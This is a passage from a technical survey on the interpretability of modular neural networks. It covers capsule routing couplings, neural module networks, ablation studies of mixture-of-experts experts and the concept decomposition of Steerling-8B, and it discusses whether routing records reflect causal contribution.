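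Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, usually for three passes in all. Training fixes the matrices, but the couplings start afresh with each image.

In a small example, two lower capsules, 1 and 2, make predictions for two higher ones, A and B. Both lower capsules predict (1, 0) for A. For B, capsule 1 predicts (1, 0) and capsule 2 predicts (−1, 0). All couplings start at 0.5, so A's total is (1, 0), which squashing shortens to a length of 0.5. The two predictions for B cancel, so B's length is 0. In step 5, each lower capsule's score for A rises by 0.5 and its score for B stays at 0. The new couplings are 0.62 to A and 0.38 to B, which increase A's length to 0.61 and leave B's at 0. Another pass would raise the couplings to A to 0.75.

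A year later the same three researchers proposed EM routing, named after expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure for finding clusters. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) sets out its steps next to those of dynamic routing, the original method. A capsule under EM routing has a pose and a separate activation, so length no longer has to indicate presence. Each higher capsule treats the predictions it receives as a cluster and computes their weighted average and spread. The smaller the spread, the higher the capsule's activation. Each lower capsule then shifts its weight towards the higher capsules whose clusters best fit its predictions. In the example, the predictions for A coincide and those for B lie on opposite sides of their average, so EM routing would favour A too.

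### The parse tree and the relevance path

A parse tree shows how words form phrases and phrases form a sentence. Sabour and colleagues hoped that routing would produce something similar for images, in which each active capsule has one parent capsule in the layer above. The digit network tests little of this because it routes between only two layers of capsules, so its tree has a single level of branches. A deeper tree would partly solve the problem of many paths, because each part would have one main route to the output.

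In *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018) proposed reading explanations directly from the couplings. Their example is an image with eyes, a nose and a mouth in the wrong arrangement. The capsules for the parts are all long, but they predict different poses for the face, so the face capsule stays short. The explanation can therefore be that the parts were present but their predictions disagreed. They also argue that routing drives the couplings of irrelevant capsules towards zero and strengthens those of capsules responsible for the answer. The strong couplings then form what they call a relevance path, which makes a backward search through the network unnecessary.

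Their evidence comes from varying the numbers in digit capsules and examining misclassified digits. They did not remove the capsules on a path to see whether the answer changed. They also describe the couplings into each higher capsule as adding up to 1, but in the original algorithm, the couplings out of each lower capsule add up to 1. In the example, 0.62 is therefore the share of capsule 1's output that goes to A, not capsule 1's share of the credit for A. The two couplings into A add up to 1.24.

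### Removing a capsule

Deleting capsule 1 from the example and running the routing again lowers A from 0.61 to 0.20 and raises B from 0 to 0.20. Capsule 2 still predicts (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, but nothing cancels its prediction for B any more. With couplings of 0.5, both totals have a length of 0.5, which squashing shortens to 0.20. Capsule 2's predictions agree equally with A and B, so its couplings stay at 0.5.

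Capsule 1's presence kept B at zero, even though its coupling to B was 0.38, which would suggest that it gave B some support. A capsule's coupling to another is therefore not the same as its causal effect on it.

One reason is that the coupling omits the prediction it multiplies. Capsules 1 and 2 have the same coupling to B but push it in opposite directions. The product of coupling and prediction, c_ij û_j|i, is more informative because these products add up exactly to s_j, capsule j's total input before squashing.

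Even the products describe only the current couplings, and deleting a capsule changes the couplings of the others. If capsule 1 is deleted and capsule 2 keeps its old couplings of 0.62 and 0.38, A's length is 0.28 and B's is 0.12. If the routing runs again, both lengths become 0.20. Part of capsule 1's effect therefore passes through capsule 2's couplings, which a path drawn through capsule 1 doesn't include. Self-repair in language models hides some of the damage from an ablation, but here the rerouting increases the damage to A.

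### Whether routing changes the answer

Couplings could still be a useful guide in practice if trained networks relied on them. Paik and colleagues tested this by comparing five routing algorithms with two substitutes that ignore agreement. One gives every link the same strength and never updates it, and the other draws each strength at random between 0.8 and 1.2. They placed a capsule layer on top of ResNet-34, a conventional 34-layer image network, and trained each combination three times. The table gives their average accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

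| Routing algorithm | Equal strengths | Random strengths | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 90.86 | 91.09 | 88.41 | 86.49 |
| EM routing | 93.03 | 93.17 | 92.56 | 92.35 |
| OptimCaps (treats routing as optimisation) | 93.39 | 93.31 | 93.16 | 92.32 |
| GroupCaps (compares predictions by distance) | 91.36 | 91.27 | 91.51 | 90.29 |
| AttnCaps (uses attention) | 93.20 | 93.08 | 70.27 | 42.57 |

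Only GroupCaps beat both substitutes, and its margin was much smaller than the variation between its runs. Routing also failed to help with rotated or shifted digits, although coping with changes of pose was a main reason for inventing capsules. On digits placed away from the centre of the image, dynamic routing scored 96.36% after three passes, while equal strengths scored 99.02%.

The most relevant result for attribution comes from networks that used routing in training but not in testing. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of objects from many angles, a network trained with three passes of dynamic routing scored 91.11%. When Paik and colleagues replaced its couplings with equal strengths, it scored 91.39%. For EM routing, the scores were 91.17% and 91.61%. This intervention on all the couplings at once may have changed individual answers, but the original couplings were evidently not needed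 to maintain overall accuracy.

In another experiment, on MNIST, Paik and colleagues compared the most active digit capsule before the final routing with the one that received the strongest links afterwards. Both gave the right digit for 95.75% of images, both were wrong for 2.50%, and only one was right for the remaining 1.75%. Routing mostly strengthened links to the capsule that was already the most active.

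Sabour and colleagues' original experiments provide some evidence for routing. With a single pass, the couplings stay at their equal starting values, so comparing one pass with three also tests routing. Three passes lowered the error rate only from 0.29% to 0.25% on single digits, but from 7.5% to 5.2% on pairs of overlapping digits. Routing is meant for images like these, where the network has to work out which strokes belong to which digit. Paik and colleagues' image sets contain no such overlaps. Couplings may therefore matter in crowded scenes and do little when there is one object to recognise.

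### Adding more capsule layers

A parse tree for a complicated scene needs several layers of capsules. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, built 121 networks with one to eight routing layers to see whether such trees appear. They trained 81 on digits and tested them on AffNIST, which contains rotated, stretched, resized and shifted MNIST digits. They trained the other 40 on CIFAR-10.

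They reasoned that a parse tree must differ between images, so they measured how much each capsule's couplings varied from one image to the next and converted the result into an effective number of parents. A capsule scores n if it sends its whole output to a single parent for each image and uses n parents equally often across images. They applied this measure to ten copies of a network with four routing layers, 16 capsules in each layer and ten output capsules. The average scores were 4.50, 1.72, 1.79 and 3.78 from the first routing layer to the last. In the middle of the network, where the tree should have combined small parts into larger ones, the links hardly depended on the image. The final layer did better, probably because its output capsules are trained directly to indicate which digit is present.

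The capsules also did not behave as intended. All 16 primary capsules were active for every image, with an average length of 0.95, so their lengths could not indicate whether a part was present. The lengths also changed when Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated, sheared, resized or shifted an image, although only the directions should have changed.

Many capsules in the middle layers stopped working during training. On average, 56% of the capsules in the third layer and 63% in the fourth were dead, meaning their length stayed near zero whatever the image. The best network with five routing layers still classified 84% of the AffNIST digits correctly, although 29 of the 32 capsules in its fourth layer were dead. Information about the ten digits must have passed almost entirely through the other three capsules. Much of it was probably in the details of their vectors, which a tree made of couplings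 would not show.

The capsules die because training adjusts the matrix leading out of a capsule in proportion to the capsule's output, and the signal that would adjust the capsule shrinks along with that matrix. Once the output and the matrix are both small, neither can recover. The output capsules avoid this because the training labels act on them directly.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as the networks grew deeper. The best networks scored 79% with two routing layers, 77% with three, 69% with four, 49% with five and 43% with six. Accuracy fell less on AffNIST, from 88% with one or two routing layers to 83% with six.

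Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that equal couplings do better than routing because dead capsules waste part of the network. Their AffNIST results support this, with equal couplings doing better in all 21 networks listed. On CIFAR-10, however, routing did better in 19 of the 21 networks listed and tied in two, and several of the deeper networks barely learned with equal couplings. The CIFAR-10 results also conflict with those of Paik and colleagues on the same photographs. ResNet-34 may explain part of the difference, since it does most of the visual processing before the capsules receive any input. Routing can evidently help a network learn, even when the resulting couplings don't form a tree.

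The method also scales poorly. The routing layer of the original network has 1.5 million weights for MNIST images. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that the same design would need about 44 billion for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best capsule network they knew of in 2023 classified 60.07% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 90% for the best conventional networks.

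### Replies and proposed repairs

Defenders can reply that these are faults of one algorithm, not of capsules in general. Mitterreiter and colleagues focused on the original design and acknowledge that there are too many variants to test them all, but they expect other methods that use a softmax over parents to have similar problems.

Two papers proposed fixes well before Mitterreiter and colleagues' study. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) attributes the vanishing training signal to dynamic routing and claims that a new routing rule allows more layers. A simplified version of the rule drops the repeated passes. *DeepCaps* (2019) attributes the difficulty to connecting every capsule to every capsule in the next layer. It instead routes blocks of neighbouring capsules together, much as a conventional image network reuses one filter across the picture. This greatly reduces the number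 of weights. In 2021, Hinton proposed GLOM, a way to build parse trees without routing, but nobody had implemented it at the time of that study.

*The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the repeated passes converge, which answers the worry that couplings depend on an arbitrary stopping point. But the proof covers only the passes between one layer and the next, so it doesn't show that a stack of such layers forms a parse tree. Convergence also doesn't make the couplings better explanations. Paik and colleagues found that more passes push the couplings towards extremes and usually reduce accuracy, so the converged values may be less informative than the values after two or three passes.

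A deep capsule network that trained well would remove the objection about scale. Researchers would still need to delete the capsules on its paths and check that the output changed as the couplings predicted.

### Keeping only the path

Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023) came closer to such a test in *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*. They kept the units on a path, set the others to zero and measured how many images the reduced network still classified correctly. For digits, they kept 35 filters in the first layer and ten units in the primary capsule layer, and they chose these numbers by trying different values on separate images. They selected the filters by average activation and the capsules by their couplings.

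The "forward" path selected capsules using their couplings to all the digits, while the "backward" path used only their couplings to the digit that the full network had predicted. The backward path is closer to a relevance path, which is supposed to explain one particular answer. With dynamic routing, the full network classified 99.1% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 95.1% for the forward path and 78.5% for the backward path. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the full network scored 91.0%, the forward path 88.3% and the backward path 87.2%.

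EM routing gave better results on MNIST, where both paths came within half a point of the full network's 98.0%, so a small set of capsules can be enough for the task. But Tawalbeh and Oramas report no comparison with the same number of capsules chosen at random, so the couplings may not explain this result. On CIFAR-10, the dynamic-routing network scored 84.3% in full and more than 99% when reduced to either path. This is hard to believe, because removing most of a network should not add 15 points on new images. They do not explain the increase, so these figures are poor evidence for the paths.

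Tawalbeh and Oramas also checked whether lower capsules respond to parts of what the higher capsules respond to. For each capsule, they mapped the pixels that most affected the network's prediction, then calculated how much of a primary capsule's map fell inside the region for the corresponding digit or object. With dynamic routing and their most lenient definition of the region, the figure was 31% for MNIST and 60% for SVHN. With a stricter definition, it was 12% and 26%. Combining the maps of 200 capsules did not increase the overlap. This is only weak evidence against a hierarchy of parts because, as they acknowledge, maps made of scattered pixels score low on this measure.

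Changing a single entry in a digit capsule's vector over a wider range than Sabour and colleagues had used often changed both the rotation and the thickness of the redrawn digit. The same entry could also control different properties for different digits, so giving a capsule a vector does not ensure that each entry has one meaning.

### Capsules with labels

In the capsule networks discussed so far, training determined which part each capsule represented. LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019), in *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, assigned the meanings in advance. Their network, X-Caps, examines scans of lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. It has six capsules, one for each visual attribute that radiologists had scored, such as how round the nodule is or how spiky its edge looks. Training makes the length of each capsule match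 the radiologists' score for that attribute. A single linear layer then uses the six capsules to compute how likely the nodule is to be malignant.

The attributes can occur together, so LaLonde and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that sets each coupling separately. A lower capsule can then contribute fully to several attributes instead of dividing its output among them. The replacement raised X-Caps' accuracy on malignancy ratings from 80.69% to 86.39%. The original capsule network scored 77.04%, and the best network they compared that was not built to be explainable scored 87.14%. For the attributes, accuracy ranged from 70.69% for lobulation (rounded bulges) to 93.10% for texture. These figures are generous because a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point of the radiologists' rating on a five-point scale, and because LaLonde and colleagues had removed the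 nodules with an average malignancy rating in the middle of the scale.

The last layer gives the exact contribution of each capsule to the scores for the five malignancy ratings, before the network converts these scores into probabilities. LaLonde and colleagues describe this as the exact contribution of each attribute to the diagnosis, but each capsule has 16 numbers, and the attribute label applies only to its length. Suppose the spikiness capsule had two numbers, and the last layer gave them weights of 1 and −1. The vectors (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) both mean a spikiness of 0.8, but the first would add 0.8 to the malignancy score and the second would subtract it. Training for malignancy also adjusts the capsules, so it could store useful information in their directions that has nothing to do with spikiness. Changing a capsule's direction while keeping its length fixed would show how much the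 diagnosis depends on direction. LaLonde and colleagues instead varied the numbers and inspected the redrawn nodules, which shows how the numbers affect the image but not how they affect the diagnosis.

*Proto-Caps* (Gallée, 2025) describes a related network that narrows this gap. The network stores several example vectors, or prototypes, for each value of each attribute, and every prototype comes from a real training image. To classify a new image, it finds the prototype nearest to each capsule's vector and bases the diagnosis on those prototypes. A radiologist can then see a nodule that the network treats as similarly round. A capsule's direction can affect the diagnosis only by changing which prototype is nearest, which leaves less room for unlabelled information. Some remains, because two prototypes with the same roundness score can have different vectors and lead to different diagnoses.

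Gallée reports better performance than earlier explainable methods on lung nodules and on a large set of chest X-rays. But the X-ray task is a weak test of whether a diagnosis can be explained through attributes. The diagnosis is whether at least one of 13 findings is present, and those findings are the attributes, so the diagnosis follows from them by definition.

In both networks, the labelled part of the explanation covers only the layer between the attribute capsules and the diagnosis. One routing layer and two convolutional layers come before it, and their units have no labels. Following the couplings down would extend the explanation by one layer, but it would end at unlabelled primary capsules and have the same weakness as any other relevance path. A radiologist can learn that a high score for spikiness made the diagnosis more serious, and with Proto-Caps can look at a similar nodule,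 but can't learn from either which features of the scan produced that score.

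## Networks assembled from modules

A neural module network has labels for several steps in a row, whereas the labelled capsule networks have them only for the last step before the diagnosis. Its designer defines a set of small networks, called modules, and names each one after an operation. A parser then connects the modules differently for each question about an image.

### A program for each question

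Suppose the question is "How many black dogs are there?" and the photograph contains a black dog, a white dog and a black cat. The parser turns the question into a program:

count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

The program runs from the inside out. An object detector first draws a box around each thing in the photograph. The find module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, the filter module lowers the probability of anything that isn't black, and the count module turns the remaining probabilities into a number. With the boxes in the order black dog, white dog, black cat, the intended outputs are:

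- find: (1, 1, 0)
- filter: (1, 0, 0)
- count: 1

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design with modules called attend, re-attend, combine, classify and measure. Later versions use different module names. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one attend module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. A re-attend module then moves the circle marks upwards, a combine module keeps the places that both sets of marks cover, and a measure module checks whether anything is left. The module for circles has the same weights in every question about circles. Training adjusts all the modules together, using only the right answers to whole questions.

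A program of this kind looks like a ready-made causal account. It lists the intermediate variables, shows which module feeds which, and can be used to predict the results of interventions. For example, if the filter module is disabled so that it passes its input on unchanged, the answer should rise from 1 to 2.

That prediction holds only if each module does what its name describes. Suppose the find module has learned to select only black dogs, so that it outputs (1, 0, 0) and filter has nothing left to remove. The answer is still 1, so training on this question gives no signal that anything is wrong. Disabling filter now doesn't change the answer, and anyone who reads the program will credit filter with excluding the white dog when find did it.

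Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that the module names are only "a notational convenience". A dog module doesn't start out as a dog detector, but they expected training to make it one because the same module has to work in many different questions. For example, a dog module that misses white dogs would cause wrong answers to "How many dogs are there?"

On artificial images of coloured shapes, Andreas and colleagues' network answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network, and the module outputs they inspected looked right. On real photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%. The score rose to 54.8% when they averaged the modules' answer with that of a second network, which receives the question but not the image and can predict, for instance, that a bear is brown. Part of each averaged answer therefore comes from outside the modules.

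The first systems also kept the parser separate from the training of the modules. According to *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey, later systems trained the two together by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for right answers. These systems no longer need a ready-made parser, but training can now also shape the program to produce right answers, whether or not its steps mean what they appear to mean.

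### Checking modules against their names

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested on two datasets whether modules perform the functions they are named for. NLVR2 contains pairs of photographs, each with a sentence that is true or false of them, such as "All the dogs are black". DROP contains passages of text with questions that require counting, comparing or arithmetic. People marked the correct output of every module for 536 examples from NLVR2 and 215 from DROP. For NLVR2, the researchers also supplied the correct programs, so parser errors could not explain wrong module outputs.

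For photographs, they compared the boxes a module selected with the boxes people had drawn. Precision is the share of the module's boxes that match a human box, and recall is the share of human boxes that the module found. The F1 score combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1. The best possible average F1 was 0.89, because the object detector doesn't always propose a suitable box.

| Network | Accuracy on NLVR2 (%) | Module outputs (F1) |
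|---|---|---|
| No modules (LXMERT, a transformer for text and images) | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Count module that also corrects for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with words isolated | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter trained first | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

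With the flexible count module, the network was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules' outputs bore little relation to the functions they were named for. The find module scored 0.12 and the filter module 0.20. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, and the count module still produced the right number, three. The count module received the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it could do the earlier modules' work itself.

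The simplest replacement only adds up the probabilities. It can't recognise a dog, so the find and filter modules have to. But it counts one dog twice if two overlapping boxes contain it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. A third version corrects these faults with fewer than 300 parameters, and it doesn't receive the visual features either.

The second change keeps information about other words out of each module's input. A transformer mixes information between words, so by the time the find module receives "car" from the phrase "red car", the numbers for "car" may also encode "red". The find module can then select only red cars, leaving nothing for the filter module to remove. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by blanking out the other words before the transformer processed the sentence. Without this change, a find module meant to locate llamas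 selected none, presumably because the sentence also mentioned eating and no llama in the picture was eating.

The third change was to train the find and filter modules first on another dataset, in which people had labelled the correct boxes. Together, the three changes raised the score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, but the score is still far below the possible 0.89. It also depends on how common an object is. The best network's find module averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

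For DROP, the score measures how little probability a module puts on the right words in the passage, so lower is better. If there is one right phrase, a module that gives it half of its probability scores 0.69, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.6. Networks trained with programs but without labels for module outputs averaged 11.2. Adding rule-generated labels for the modules that find numbers and dates lowered the average to 6.5, and the answers improved slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100.

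The choice of modules also mattered here. In networks trained without example programs, one module could skip the reasoning steps and pick an answer straight from the passage. Removing it improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 but worsened the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. A network without modules for sorting and comparing scored 8.4, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as a deterioration. That is true only in comparison with the 6.5 scored by the network that had labels for module outputs.

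On NLVR2, networks whose modules did their named jobs didn't cope better with new combinations, and the network with the worst module outputs tended to do best. On DROP, supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3 when networks were trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning in this research than in most work on causal attribution. Subramanian and colleagues checked whether each module's output was correct, but did not alter the outputs to see how the answer changed. A find module could mark every dog correctly while a flexible count module used the visual features instead. A count module that only adds up probabilities gets all its information about the image from find and filter, so they must affect the count. Even so, find scored only 0.31 for faithfulness and filter 0.32.

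### Specialisation without labels

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules that form in ordinary networks without being named. They trained the networks, froze their weights and then searched for the weights that each part of a task needs. A second round of training learned a mask that either kept each weight or set it to zero. Because keeping a weight carried a penalty, the mask left only a small working subnetwork.

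In one task, a network had to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, and give the last two digits of each. The sums had different input and output neurons, and although a single adder in the middle could have served both, the networks learned a separate one for each. Removing the weights for the first sum from a recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps, lowered accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left the second sum at 100%. In a plain layered network, accuracy after the removal was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

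In another task, addition and multiplication shared all their inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks separate different functions but don't reuse one part for the same function in two places. Whether two computations share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on whether the computations are the same, so someone looking for "the adder" in such a network would find only one of two adders.

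They found a similar separation in image classifiers. Removing the weights needed only for aeroplanes made the network misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, and had little effect on other classes. In principle, a trained mask can find a subnetwork that can do a task even though the full network does it another way. The double-addition result is less open to this objection, because removing the chosen weights also destroyed the network's ability to do the task.

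The designer can also provide separate modules and let training assign their jobs. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models to see whether this works. Their artificial tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and the modular networks had one module per rule. In the simplest tasks, a rule is a way of weighting two numbers before adding them, and the input includes a label that identifies the rule. Each module m produces an answer y_m and the network combines them as

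y = Σ p_m y_m

where p_m is the module's share of the output. With perfect specialisation, each rule has its own module, whose share is 1 whenever that rule applies.

One module may handle two rules while another goes unused, which Mittal and colleagues call collapse. One of their measures is 1 − R × (the least-used module's average share of use), where R is the number of modules. With four modules used equally, that share is 0.25 and the measure is 0. If the share falls to 0.05, the measure is 0.8, and if the module is never used, the measure is 1. A separate measure compares the table of rules and modules with the nearest one-to-one assignment.

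Modular networks usually beat a single large network, but often only slightly. Networks with the right assignment of modules to rules built in did best most of the time, especially when there were many rules, so specialisation was worth learning, but training on answers alone didn't produce it. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, and they persisted even when the modules' shares could depend only on the rule's label. The tasks were artificial and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each model, so better training might narrow the gap. The measures of collapse and specialisation also record only which module was active for which rule, not what the module computed.

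### Experts in language models

The modular design in widest use is the mixture-of-experts language model. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, name Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini as examples. Developers adopted the design mainly to save computation. It replaces the MLP in a transformer block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The layer's output is

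y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x)

where x is the token's current representation, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. The sum covers only the selected experts. In OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers, each layer has 64 experts and the router selects eight. That allows about 4.4 billion different selections per layer.

The router's choices are easy to record, and they often vary with the subject or language of the text. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the average weight that each expert received on Hebrew and on English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts received measurably more weight on one language than on the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Such a record does not by itself show that the experts with the largest weights are responsible for the output.

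An expert's contribution depends on its output as well as its weight, just as a capsule's contribution depends on its output as well as its coupling. Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.6 and its unweighted output would add 0.1 to the correct word's score, while expert B has a weight of 0.2 and its unweighted output would add 2. Their contributions are 0.06 and 0.4, so B contributes nearly seven times as much with a third of the weight. Removing B would still change little if other experts supplied the same information.

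Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing records predict the effects of ablation. They used four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete, such as how often an expert runs and how large its activations are. At 200 positions in a text, they ranked the active experts by one statistic, replaced the top expert's output with zero, and did the same for the bottom expert. If the statistic measured importance, removing the top expert should have done more damage. They ran this test for each statistic at five layers in each of three models, for a total of 60 tests.

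None of the 60 met the standard of evidence. The same test with the router's weight for the current token succeeded only in the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was small (0.231 standard deviations). One of the 60 showed an effect nearly as large (about 0.22), but a second statistical test didn't confirm it. The results therefore don't rule out weak relationships, but they do show that routing statistics are a poor guide to what a particular expert did for a particular token.

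The experts in OLMoE's early layers are largely redundant. In the first ten layers, removing seven of a token's eight active experts from any layer tested lowered the probability of the correct next token by only about 8% on average. In the last layer, removing two lowered it by about 14% and removing seven by about 35%. Because removing almost any expert from an early layer looks harmless, a method that uses routing statistics to pick experts to remove can appear to work there without identifying the unimportant ones.

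### Removing families of experts

Groups of experts might have separate functions even if single experts don't. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* on Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts. Eight of the experts run for each token, alongside one that always runs. They chose six families, each made up of the 16 experts whose use rose most on one kind of text: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code or general reasoning. They recorded these choices before removing anything.

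A family counted as a module if removing it damaged its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged every other subject of the same kind at most a third as much as its own. Only the Arabic family clearly met both conditions. Removing it raised the model's average loss on Arabic text by 1.80, so the typical probability of the right next token fell to about a sixth of what it had been. The threshold set by random removals was 0.64, and the largest rise in another language was 0.43, for English.

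The other verdicts depended on the measurement. Spanish passed on one collection of texts, but on another, removing the Spanish family also damaged Arabic almost exactly a third as much as Spanish. Mathematics looked separate when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability of correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems, removing the mathematics family lowered its score by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, although these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Removing the code family made the model much worse at predicting code but did not measurably change its performance on 60 programming problems.

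A looser statistical rule would have also counted Spanish and mathematics as modules, bringing the total to three out of six. The researchers also checked their method on a Qwen3 model that other work had described as having separate language and task experts, and found the expected separation. But their reported result is about which experts ran, so it doesn't confirm that the ablation test would detect a module there.

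The result also depends on how experts are removed. Salomone and colleagues blocked experts at the router, which then selected others in their place, whereas Engmann and colleagues set an expert's output to zero without replacing it. Blocking measures how much worse the substitutes are, so it can make a family look unimportant simply because good substitutes exist.

Experts may specialise in something narrower than broad subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes the tokens that the router sends to an expert from the words that the expert's output makes more likely, since an expert could be specialised in one sense and not the other. According to Salomone and colleagues, it concludes that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identified experts involved in answering individual questions.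 Switching off those experts made the model lose the correct answer more often than switching off random ones, but far from always. The method worked less well when the model could answer the question in more than 80% of the languages tested, possibly because such knowledge is stored more robustly.

### What happens inside an expert

An expert is a small network that can hold several features in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues studied this in toy models that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. With the same total number of weights, models divided into experts had less superposition than undivided ones, and superposition fell as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts can't interfere if only one expert runs at a time. The undivided model still reconstructed its input more accurately, though the gap was smaller with more experts.

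Less superposition didn't mean that each expert represented one feature. In one experiment, the researchers trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one, and 152 represented two or more. Experts with one clean feature handled 67% of the inputs in which that feature appeared alone, but only 17.9% of all inputs that contained it, compared with 9.6% of inputs overall. So even in a toy model, the presence of a feature was a weak guide to which expert would run.

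When Chaudhari and colleagues set up the router at the start of training to assign each expert its own set of features, the number of experts without a clean feature fell to 335, and an expert's clean features always went to that expert when they appeared alone. Real language models don't come with a list of features to assign, and these toy models had no attention and only one layer of experts.

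A more drastic option is to make each expert so simple that it can only do one thing. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used experts that each write along a single direction, so only the amount varies. It reports that these experts have recognisable meanings and that changing them can steer the model. The combined effect of two experts in different layers was close to the sum of their separate effects, but two experts in the same layer interfered with each other. Near-additivity across layers would make it much easier to divide credit among experts, if it also holds for more than two at a time.

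### What the wiring settles

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates a model's wiring from the computation that its parts perform. A modular design makes some of the wiring known in advance, which is most useful for ruling out causes without an ablation. For example, if a count module receives only probabilities, the colour of a dog can affect the count only by changing those probabilities. Similarly, if OLMoE's router selects eight experts for a token, the other 56 in that layer add nothing to the token's representation there.

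The wiring shows much less about the parts that did run. A find module passes on one number per box, which a person can compare with the photograph. An expert adds a long list of numbers to the residual stream, where every later layer can read it, and the router's record doesn't show what those numbers mean or which later parts use them. To find out, a designer would have to restrict what each expert can pass on, or train its output to match a known quantity. Subramanian and colleagues could do that training for dogs because people had already drawn boxes around them, but nobody has comparable labels for the intermediate steps of a general language model.

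## Concept layers in a language model: Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be explainable, has produced labels for one intermediate step of a general language model. Its software labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones of voice. Its model Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion weights, computes these concepts just before its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and gives the developer's own figures for its performance and interpretability.

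### The concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020. A network with this design first estimates concepts that people have named, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. A network that identifies birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then use those estimates to score each species. Every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as the right answer. If the second step is a weighted sum, a concept's contribution is its estimated value times its weight. A person can also correct an estimate and see what the network then predicts.

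If a model predicts only from named concepts, those concepts have to contain everything the prediction needs. Six attributes were enough for X-Caps, the capsule network for lung nodules. A language model also has to choose between "a" and "the", continue a rhyme and close a bracket, and a list of topics doesn't determine these choices. Steerling-8B therefore has two more channels, one for patterns the model finds by itself and one for whatever is left over.

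### Adding up a score

An ordinary transformer ends with a hidden state h at each position, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The output layer multiplies h by a list of weights, W_y, for each possible token y and adds up the results to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the embeddings of the known concepts, which have labels, with each embedding multiplied by its concept's activation. An embedding is a direction learned in training, and a small network gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is calculated in the same way from about 100,000 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The third part is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û.

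Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score divides in the same way:

score(y) = Σ activation × (embedding · W_y) + ε · W_y

where the sum runs over all known and discovered concepts. The following numbers are invented. They show how the model might score "dog" as the last word of "The vet examined the dog".

| Part | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
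| Animals (known) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Veterinary medicine (known) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal tone (known) | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.5 |
| Score for "dog" | | | 3.5 |

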